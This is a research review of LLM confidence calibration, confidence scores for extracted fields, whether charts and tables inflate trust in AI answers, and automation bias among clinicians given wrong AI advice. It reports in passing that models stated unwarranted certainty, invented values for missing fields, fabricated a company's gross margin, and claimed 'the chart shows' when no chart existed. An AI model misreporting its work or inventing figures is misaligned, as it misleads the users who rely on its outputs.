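*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) used short logic stories to test whether Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, expresses doubt when it should. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. The model has to say whether it is in the blue box. The right response is "it might be", "I don't know" or a low confidence score, depending on the prompt. In the 300 stories that left the question open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when the prompt offered "I don't know", and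 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

The scoring was lenient, because only a 5 counted as certain, but the numerical prompt was ambiguous. The model had to rate its confidence in the answer to the yes/no question without stating an answer first, so a 5 could mean certainty that the pencil was in the blue box or certainty that nobody could tell. This ambiguity may account for some of the difference between 14% and 80%.

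The researchers also looked for features (patterns of activity inside the model) that led it to write words such as "might". Amplifying the 20 strongest during generation corrected 32 of 34 answers that expressed overconfidence in words. It also turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", so hedging and abstention seem to share some mechanisms. But it corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. In those cases, the model had already given the token "5" a probability of about 95%, which left little room to change the result. The experiment covers one small model with its reasoning mode off, but it shows that a model can have a usable signal of doubt that doesn't affect the score it writes.

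The results for trained models are different. Eikema and colleagues also trained a numerical version of OLMo 2, and it was about as faithful as the verbal one, scoring 0.81 against 0.78 on their main set of questions. An added component calculates the number from the model's internal state, so the model doesn't write it as text. This shows that a system can learn to report a model's confidence about equally well in either form, but not that a model will fill in a "confidence" field faithfully just because a prompt asks it to.

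Evidence from models not specifically trained to express doubt is mixed. Terranova and colleagues compared 23 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by verbal hedges and then by the confidence figures the models wrote, which tended to be multiples of five, as people's often are. On open questions, which the team tested with fewer models, hedges did better than token probabilities, but both were very poorly calibrated (ECE of 0.49 against 0.54). Tao and colleagues found almost the same average AUROC for requested hedges and numbers, but the better choice depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with hedges (0.82 against 0.49), while GPT-5 did better with numbers (0.72 against 0.53).

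Numerical confidence ratings can also be very well calibrated on a narrow task. *Unknown is not normal*, a 2026 study, examines software that extracts facts from clinical notes to calculate risk scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its confidence in claims that a finding was present or absent, and the ratings had an ECE of only 0.014. That is far better than any result in the question-answering tests, perhaps because the model could look for the finding in the note instead of relying on memory. But a low ECE doesn't show that the ratings would help a doctor find the wrong claims.

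### Confidence scores for single fields

Most structured outputs contain many values, and a reader given a single score for the whole record can't tell which one to check. Goh and Mueller (2026) report in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* that GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right when it extracted personal details such as names and card numbers from documents. But each record had 56 fields, and only 46% of the records were free of errors. Someone who spot-checked a few fields would probably conclude that the records were fine.

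Programmers can easily get a confidence score for each field from the model's token probabilities or by asking the model to rate itself. Kumar tested both methods on 267 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from business invoices. GPT-4o got about 27% of them wrong. Kumar also used marked examples to train classifiers, which predict whether a field is right.

| Source of the score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
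| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Model's own rating, 0–100 | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier using text-recognition data | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 | 0.199 |

The two scores that take little compute were better than chance, but too high to be useful without adjustment. With a 50% cut-off, either would have accepted almost every field. Kumar's explanation is that many errors come from the document. If a scan is blurred and the text-recognition software misreads a digit, the model may copy the wrong digit with high confidence. The software also records how legible each word was, and a classifier that used this record did better than one that used the model's token probabilities.

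Token probabilities are a better signal than the first row suggests. A classifier that used several statistics about them, along with the type of field, raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on about a thousand labelled fields, before Kumar added any information about the document.

The full system also has GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once with a prompt that asks for the value of each field and once with a prompt that asks for a list of the values it can find. Kumar reports that the first prompt tends to produce invented values for missing fields, much as strict forms did in PhantomFill, while the second tends to leave out values that don't stand out on the page. A value that appears only in the first reading is therefore suspect. Adding the second reading raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928.

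Kumar's most striking practical claim can't be right as stated. The paper reports that if people check the least certain 20% of fields, the other 80% will be 99.1% accurate. But GPT-4o got only about 73% of all fields right, so even if certainty ranked the fields perfectly, the top 80% could be at most about 92% accurate. The AUROC figures don't depend on this claim, but a company shouldn't rely on it when deciding how much to check.

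Goh and Mueller use a second model instead of a trained classifier, so they need no labeled examples. Their method, CONSTRUCT, sends the document and the extracted record to the second model five times in parallel. Depending on the prompt, the model scores the whole record, scores every field, or identifies the fields that look wrong before giving an overall score. CONSTRUCT averages the results. In one of their examples, the vendor's name scores 0.99, but an invoice date of 31 February scores 0.03.

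Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four datasets with outputs from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records in every case, even though the checker was GPT-4.1-mini, which is smaller than some of the models it checked. For single fields, it also did better than asking the checker for scores directly. When Goh and Mueller did ask directly, the scores were more reliable if the checker judged one field at a time than if it filled in a JSON record with scores for all of them. A confidence column that a model completes in one pass may therefore be less reliable than scores requested field by field.

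Both papers come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Kumar works at Perfios, a software company, and Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, whose clients in finance and insurance use CONSTRUCT. Each paper compares its method with simpler alternatives that its authors chose and set up, and Goh and Mueller also prepared the test data. Buyers have reason to be cautious about the size of the reported advantage until an independent team has measured it. Goh and Mueller have published their code and data, so an independent test of their method would be fairly easy to run.

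## Whether readers trust charts, diagrams and tables more than prose

According to premise 4, readers accept an answer more readily when it comes as a chart, diagram or table than as prose. Psychologists were testing this years before ChatGPT appeared, and one striking result came from a study of how people read about a medicine.

### A chart with nothing new in it

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, published an experiment in which people read a description of a medicine. Some also saw a graph that only repeated information from the text. According to Cornell's press release, 96.6% of those who saw the graph believed that the medicine reduced illness, compared with 67.7% of those who didn't. Because the graph added no information, the whole 29-point difference would count as unearned authority.

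Tal and Wansink thought that graphs persuade people by looking scientific, and they reported that the graph had more influence on people with more faith in science. But the graph may instead have helped people see how well the medicine had worked, in which case they were responding to the evidence. Larkin and Simon pointed out that two versions of the same information can differ in how easily readers can use them.

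*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) tested this alternative in four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms, with 623 participants in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve people's understanding of the drug's effectiveness, though probably only very slightly. Dragicevic and Jansen allow that the original effect may appear under conditions their experiments lacked, but with this many participants, they would probably have detected a difference close to 29 points.

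The original paper's history is another reason for caution. In September 2018 Cornell found that Wansink had committed scientific misconduct, including data falsification. Wansink denied fraud and resigned, effective the following June. Journals have retracted more than a dozen of Wansink's papers, but the chart paper had not been retracted by March 2018, when Discover looked into it in *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). Tal told the magazine that Wansink was only the second author, and that Tal had designed, run and analysed the study alone. Tal also said that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and found the same result.

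The misconduct finding doesn't show that this experiment was faulty. Tal defends the result by reanalysing the old data, but that can't show whether new participants would behave the same way. The replications tested that and found no gain in persuasion, so the 96.6% figure is poor evidence for premise 4.

### Tables and text with the same content

Few studies have tested tables directly, but one of them is very good. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, studied "fact boxes", short tables of a treatment's benefits and harms. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal approved the design before the researchers collected the data. They randomly assigned 2,305 people in the UK to read either a fact box or a text with the same content, about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults.

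| | Fact box | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Trust in the information (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| Would recommend the treatment to a relative | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| How engaging the message was (1–5) | 3.70 | 3.45 |

People understood the table better and found it more engaging, but they didn't trust it more. The sample was large enough to show that any increase in trust in this experiment was almost certainly negligible. The 95% interval for the table's effect on trust, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about −0.10 to +0.04 on a five-point scale.

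One later result points the other way. About six weeks after the first survey, 65.4% of the fact-box readers who returned would recommend the treatment, compared with 58.5% of the text readers. That gap is unlikely to be chance if taken alone. However, Brick and colleagues had planned to test how much each person's decision changed between the two surveys, and format had no significant effect on that change (p = 0.12). Recommending the treatment is also a poor measure of whether readers believed the message, because the message listed harms as well as benefits.

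The study has two larger limitations as a test of premise 4. It measured trust with a questionnaire, and people may act on a table more readily than they admit. Everything in the fact boxes was also meant to be accurate, so the experiment couldn't test whether a table makes people accept errors. The survey company accidentally left out the sources for the evidence, and an AI's table of figures often has no source either. About 3% of the people who left comments mentioned the missing sources, and some said they couldn't judge trustworthiness without one.

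Even comprehension doesn't always improve with tables. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, covers three earlier comparisons of tables with text, all of which measured comprehension and not trust. It reports a clear advantage for tables on ear infections (85% of answers correct, against 72% for text), but no significant difference on prostate cancer (61% against 64%) or breast cancer (60% against 61%).

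### Exact figures as a sign of confidence

A table might still gain authority from the exact figures in it. For example, Bing invented a gross margin of 58.7% for Lululemon, which looks like a figure taken from a source. Brick and colleagues put the same numbers in both versions of their message, so they couldn't detect this effect.

*Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues at UCLA on how people respond to precise numbers. In the first, volunteers saw other people's supposed answers to geography questions and judged how confident those people had been. They attributed more confidence to people whose answers had more digits, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21. In the second, volunteers played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right* and could use suggestions from an audience.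 They preferred advisers who suggested prices like $63 to those who suggested prices like $60. The second experiment is better evidence of trust than a rating, because the volunteers had to choose whose advice to use.

Both experiments varied the content, since 20.85 miles and 21 miles are different claims. They therefore show the effect of giving more digits than the evidence supports, which a model could do as easily in a sentence as in a table. When a program turns "nearly 70,000" into 70,000, it drops the hedge but adds no digits, so the effect of precision wouldn't explain why anyone believed the result.

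The effect also depends on what readers think of the source. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain it by the rules of cooperative conversation. People assume that speakers will be as precise as their knowledge allows, so they treat a precise figure as a sign of knowledge. In their earlier experiments, precision stopped influencing people who had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. By that reasoning, a chatbot's decimals should not influence someone who already distrusts it, but someone who regards it as an expert may take them as a sign that it looked the number up. In five marketing experiments, people evaluated information from AI more favourably when it was in a precise format, which suggests that many consumers do see AI as a knowledgeable source.

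Decimals can also make a figure less believable. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* found that people believed estimates of their health risks less when the numbers had decimal places. A possible reason is the "congruence principle" of the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes. Under this principle, an estimate should be only as precise as its subject allows, and people lose credibility when they give exact predictions of things nobody can calculate. An expert could know the exact distance between two cities, but a person's chance of getting cancer doesn't seem like something anyone could know to a tenth of a percentage point. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* compares its result with earlier interviews in which people seemed to find ranges of risk more credible than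 single figures, although a later experiment didn't confirm this.

Round numbers have an advantage too, because people process them more quickly and tend to like what is easy to process. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* concludes that the literature supports competing predictions about precise and round numbers. I expect exact figures to add the most authority where readers know that exact figures exist, as in a table of last quarter's earnings but not in a forecast for 2040.

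### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

Researchers have put diagrams of an AI's reasoning through a harder test than tables by deliberately including wrong answers. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write an argument map for each puzzle in a set. An argument map shows premises, conclusions and objections, with lines connecting each claim to the claims it supports or opposes. The software then turned each map into both a graph and a text.

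Each of the 204 participants saw one format and worked on one kind of puzzle, verbal or visual. In the verbal puzzles, participants worked out, for example, when somebody could have gone to the park, given where they were at other times. In the visual puzzles, they chose the picture that completed a pattern of shapes. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave their own answer, read the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer in five of the 15.

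Wang and colleagues held content fixed more carefully than most researchers do. Their text contained everything in the full version of the graph. But the graph's boxes showed only short phrases until the reader moved the mouse over them, so some readers probably saw less of the reasoning. The text also had headings and bullet points, so the study compared a graph with well-organised text, not plain paragraphs.

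Wang and colleagues define "over-trust" as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people followed. This measures behaviour, so it is the same as over-reliance. They define "appropriate trust" as the share of all answers that people either accepted when right or rejected when wrong.

| Change from text to graph (percentage points) | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong AI answer | −14.4 | about +11 (not significant) |
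| Rejected a right AI answer | about +3 (not significant) | +18.6 |
| Replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Appropriate trust | about +3 (not significant) | −16.5 |

The approximate values come from the paper's regression coefficients. The researchers coded each condition as −1 or +1, so the gap between the graph's effects on the two kinds of puzzle is four times the interaction coefficient. For over-trust, the gap is 4 × (−0.064), or −25.6 points. Since the effect on verbal puzzles was −14.4 points, the effect on visual puzzles was about +11.

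On verbal puzzles, people with the graph followed fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more right ones, which is the opposite of what premise 4 predicts. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where over-trust fell by 19.9 points. On visual puzzles, the graph made people's decisions worse, mainly because they rejected right answers. Critics of structured output usually worry about the other error, accepting wrong answers.

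The visual puzzles offer some evidence of the effect that critics describe. If the estimate of 11 points is right, the graph made some bad reasoning more believable, and Wang and colleagues think it gave flawed reasoning unwarranted credibility. But two thirds of the AI's answers were right, and people rejected many more of those when shown the graph. Combining both changes, people accepted roughly 9 points fewer of the AI's answers to visual puzzles and roughly 7 points fewer of its answers to verbal ones. By these rough figures, the graphs reduced the authority of the AI's answers overall, even though its accuracy was the same in both formats.

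The difference between the two kinds of puzzle probably comes from the errors the AI made in each. In the verbal puzzles, its typical mistake was a wrong inference from correct evidence. An argument map shows each inference as a separate step, so a reader can find the bad one. In the visual puzzles, the AI more often described the shapes incorrectly. A box with a false description looks the same as a box with a true one, so the reader has to check the picture to tell them apart. People seem to have checked the picture less with the graph, since they spent 28 seconds on each visual puzzle instead of 37.

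A related cause may explain why the graph did poorly when the AI was right. Wang and colleagues suggest that readers had to keep the pattern of shapes in mind while working through an abstract diagram about it. Readers who couldn't connect the two would have had little reason to change their own answer. Participants asked for colours and highlights on the pictures themselves, so a diagram drawn over the shapes might work much better than an argument map.

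People preferred the format that served them worse. On verbal puzzles, they were 0.76 points less satisfied with the graph than with the text and found it harder to use. On visual puzzles, they were 0.74 points more satisfied with the graph and considered it more helpful. One participant who used the graph on verbal puzzles complained that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". The graph was working as intended there, because the participant had noticed an error. A company that chose between these formats by asking its users would have picked the wrong one for both kinds of puzzle.

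### Explanations for doctors

Doctors might respond differently, since they have the expertise to question an AI's reasoning. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners in China to diagnose lung diseases with help from a conversational AI. Each doctor made 40 diagnoses, using four formats of explanation at both high and low AI reliability.

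| Format of explanation | Trust (1–5) | Correct diagnoses | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 4.17 | 96.4% | 92 s |
| Decision tree | 4.05 | 97.3% | 93 s |
| Flowchart | 3.53 | 95.5% | 106 s |
| Table | 3.02 | 96.8% | 88 s |

Highlighted text came first and the table came last. The researchers had predicted that highlighted text would come last, as it should have if structure itself inspired trust. Doctors who preferred highlighted text said it was the format they knew best from other chatbots and that it let them read the evidence in context. This suggests that familiarity matters more than how formal an explanation looks, at least for these doctors.

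The formats had only roughly the same content. Chu and colleagues say they added no diagnostic evidence to any of them, but the highlighted text kept the full context, while a table has to leave much of it out. Doctors may have trusted the table less because it contained less information. As in the fact-box experiment, the study measured trust with a questionnaire, and the published results don't show how often doctors accepted the AI's wrong suggestions in each format. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but there was little room for it to differ, since doctors got at least 95% of cases right with every format.

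The trust ratings also need some caution. For the more reliable AI, the paper reports a mean of 4.66 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.10. That is almost the largest spread possible with that mean, and it would require nearly every score to be a 5 or a 1. Scores on a questionnaire with several items are rarely distributed that way, so the figures may contain a mistake.

A larger experiment had a different purpose but addressed a similar question. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. Those who saw the step-by-step explanation got 9.7 percentage points more cases right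 than those who saw the list, and 12.2 points more than those who worked alone.

Spitzer and colleagues used a separate prompt for each format and kept whatever GPT-4 wrote, so the advice differed in content as well as format. Their results therefore don't establish that continuous reasoning helps doctors more than a structured list does.

| GPT-4's advice | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
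| Brief diagnosis | 75% | 63 words |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 209 words |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 189 words |

GPT-4's single diagnosis in the step-by-step version was right 15 points more often than the first diagnosis on its list. Radiologists who simply followed the AI would therefore have done better with the step-by-step version even if the format had no influence on them. The radiologists also differed between groups. After adjusting for their experience and other characteristics, the paper reports a difference of only 3.9 points between the step-by-step and list groups, which could easily be chance.

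The list also conveyed the most doubt of any form, since it gave several diagnoses in order of likelihood. The right diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases, yet the radiologists who used it did only 2.5 points better than those who had no AI, which was not a significant difference. Listing the alternatives evidently didn't enable them to pick the right one. Readers of hedged answers had the same trouble in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

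### Displays that add information

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of a display that persuades people more than it should. "Trust junk" is material that makes people trust a model without helping them judge it. The researchers built a deliberately unfair model of who would pass the American bar exam, which predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

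The model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting a pass for every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the time, because so many pass, but the 83 participants didn't know this. Each judged whether eight candidates would pass, after seeing the model's prediction in one of three displays. The smallest gave the candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about who had developed the model. A larger one added statistics about the model's accuracy. The fullest also had histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates.

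| | Fullest display | Other two displays combined |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |

The displays were accurate, but none showed that the model used only race and sex. The extra material also made people less likely to notice a problem. Of the 28 participants with the smallest display, 12 mentioned issues with race or gender in the predictions, more than in either of the other groups. People with the fullest display gave the model a trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those with the smallest.

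Agreement rose by 13 points while the model stayed the same, so the result fits the pattern of unearned authority. But Correll and colleagues varied the amount of information, not its format, and they had no prose condition. The histograms may have persuaded people because they were charts. Or the same scores in a paragraph might have worked just as well, because people may take a long explanation as a sign that somebody has considered everything. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone had a similar effect on people who read plain text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a fourth group that read the contents of the fullest display as prose.

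Adding information doesn't always raise trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for answers about scientific papers that separates the AI's claims and matches them with evidence from the papers. People who used both this interface and an ordinary one reported less trust in the AI when using the structured one (p = 0.015). Here, too, the content differed, because the structured interface gave readers evidence that they would otherwise have had to find. The result probably differs from that for trust junk because readers could use the evidence to find the AI's errors, whereas a histogram of exam scores couldn't show them how the bar exam model worked.

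The lower trust in the *PaperTrail* experiment didn't lead to significantly lower reliance. The researchers note that time was short and several participants did little editing of the AI's answers, so people may have had doubts without acting on them. With only 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the questionnaires in the fact-box and physician experiments, because a format can change how much trust people report without much changing their behaviour.

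### Novices who ask for charts

In all these experiments, researchers chose the format. Chatbot users often request a chart themselves, and many couldn't have made it without help. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people with no training in data analysis or design. (This is a different Lee from those who studied tool calling and formatted answers.) The participants used ChatGPT to explore data about films or cars, in 60 sessions altogether, and then described the experience in interviews.

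ChatGPT often had to make choices that the participants hadn't considered. For a task about which film genres perform better, it might compare total profits or average profits, which can lead an investor to very different conclusions. Sometimes its answer didn't include which it had used. It also described patterns that weren't in the chart, and in some cases wrote "the chart shows" when it hadn't produced a chart. The researchers identified trust in such output and limited verification of it among the main themes of the conversations and interviews.

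The study had no prose condition, so it can't show that participants would have been more sceptical of a written answer. It does identify a problem with using ChatGPT's charts to check its claims. Someone who doubts a sentence such as "action films earn the most" can normally check it against the chart, but when ChatGPT has made the sentence and the chart, both may contain the same mistake. If ChatGPT added up profits when it should have averaged them, the chart will match the sentence, and a novice who compares the two will find nothing wrong. To find the error, the novice would have to go back to the data they had asked ChatGPT to analyse.

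## Automation bias and the checking of finished-looking work

Novices who trust ChatGPT's charts without checking them may be showing automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision-support software. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a cockpit display reports a fire, or overlook a falling oil-pressure gauge because no warning light came on.

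Structured outputs can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when someone copies Bing's invented gross margin into a report. They can also lead people to miss what the output leaves out. Someone who takes a missing arrow in a software diagram as proof that there is no call may overlook one. Most of the careful trials of automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice and compare doctors' decisions with known answers.

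### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

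| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers may reflect gains in accuracy from correct advice as well as over-reliance. Nobody read mammograms without advice, so there is no baseline for separating the two. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often it does in practice.

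The AI's advice was a BI-RADS category, one value from a fixed list, which is about as terse as structured output gets. Category 3 means "probably benign", which expresses doubt about the patient, but an AI that scored 3 and 4 almost equally would still have to give one without showing how close they were. Readers could also switch on a heatmap, as the captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show. In the same press release, Dratsch proposes displaying the AI's confidence as a safeguard, but the experiment didn't include hedged advice, so we can't tell from it whether hedging would have helped.

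An overlapping team tested whether other kinds of information would help (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*). In their study, 92 radiologists rated 15 pairs of mammograms. Some saw only the AI's suggested category. Others could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, or a heatmap and a list of features such as the shape and density of a mass. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, and radiologists tended to follow them whatever else they could see. Videos that praised AI or warned of its faults also made little difference.

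None of this extra material included the probability that the AI was wrong. The response form also left out BI-RADS category 0, the rating for an incomplete assessment, so radiologists who wanted more images before deciding had to choose another rating.

The null result on explanations isn't settled. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, a study of six radiologists, highlighting the image regions behind the AI's suggestion cut automation bias from 36.1% to about 17% in cases with deliberately wrong advice. Both studies were small, and the earlier one was a pilot.

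A percentage can also mislead people, although it leaves more room for doubt than a category. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented cases. Each included an AI's estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage, with a short interpretation. Residents early in their training chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right, but in 45.3% when it was badly wrong. Advanced residents did almost as well with badly wrong estimates as with right ones (89.3% against 90.7%).

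The less experienced residents seem to have sensed a problem without knowing how to correct it, since their median confidence was 3 out of 5 in the wrong estimates and 4 in the right ones. But the percentage in "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" again described the patient's risk, and didn't show whether the estimate was well founded or a guess.

Experience also mattered in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable. When the AI marked a false finding on those scans, they rated only 7 as unremarkable. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable in both conditions. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were less resistant to the AI's errors, perhaps because assigning a category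 involves more judgment than dismissing a marked spot.

### Missing what the system did not flag

Readers may also stop looking where an AI has marked nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial system that outlined suspicious regions and scored each one out of 100. In the 14 cases where the system had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second with AI.

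False alarms did less harm. In 14 cancer-free cases where the AI had marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, which had marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured readers and helped them reject weak suggestions, but the experiment had no version without scores for comparison.

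The results need some caution because every reader worked unaided first, and the test contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would. But they reveal a problem with leaving low-scoring regions blank. The system displayed a region only if its score was at least 10, so a region with a score of 9 looked the same as one with a score of 0. A table of business risks that omits everything below some threshold has the same problem, because its author has no row in which to mark doubt about an omitted risk.

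Lists can also look more complete than they are. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that this affected the radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists of five possible diagnoses. They cite research on branching diagrams suggesting that people overlook missing options more when they are shown more options. The radiologists who used the lists were also much more likely to give GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong.

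| Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also right. With the list, radiologists agreed with GPT-4 slightly less often when it was right and at least twice as often when it was wrong. Among these medical studies, this result comes closest to showing that a format can make people accept errors, and the list conveyed more doubt than the other formats.

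However, GPT-4's first choice on the list was also wrong more often than its step-by-step diagnosis. Radiologists might have made the extra mistakes on their own, and so matched GPT-4 without following it. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage in accuracy. Few cases met that condition, so the question is still open.

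### Training, warnings and human advice

Training in AI didn't prevent automation bias in a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations.

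These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 23 points on the other three. The effect on people who read the flawed advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. As Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group either, so the course may have helped somewhat.

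Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. An earlier experiment that Sánchez describes supports them. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy suffered about equally. On this view, the name "automation bias" is partly misleading, because a colleague's confident note could do as much damage as a chatbot's confident answer. The damage would depend on whether readers have the knowledge, time and reason to check what they read.

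A visible warning can prompt people to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which 72 physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that the lack of any sign of doubt was part of the problem. However, the researchers calculated the ratings from the judgments of three other models, so those models had already done some of the physicians' checking. An expression of doubt from the model that made the mistake might well help less.

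Results outside the laboratory are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the researchers looked for signs that physicians were adopting AI-written assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had received the chatbot's reports from notes by those who hadn't. This test would probably have detected wholesale copying, but it would have missed a few physicians who each followed a wrong statement.

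Errors can mislead professionals whether they come as a bare category, as with the radiologists, or as written recommendations from a chatbot, as with the physicians. Comparing the 60-point gap in one trial with the 12-point gap in the other doesn't show which form is more misleading, because the tasks, the doctors and the share of wrong advice all differed. None of these trials gave doctors the same wrong diagnosis as both a category and a sentence.

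### Less questioning of artifacts

The critics' claim is mainly about everyday work, where nobody plants errors and users decide what to check. Anthropic (2026) studied such work in its AI Fluency Index, published in February. It sampled 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January, all with several exchanges, of which 1,209 included artifacts. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use.

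| What the user did | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

The three drops are small but probably not due to chance. If the conversations were independent, samples of this size would seldom differ by more than about 3 points by chance, whatever the underlying rates. The drops are also surprising given how much people refined their artifacts. Across the whole sample, users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, so all else being equal, conversations with artifacts should have contained more questioning.

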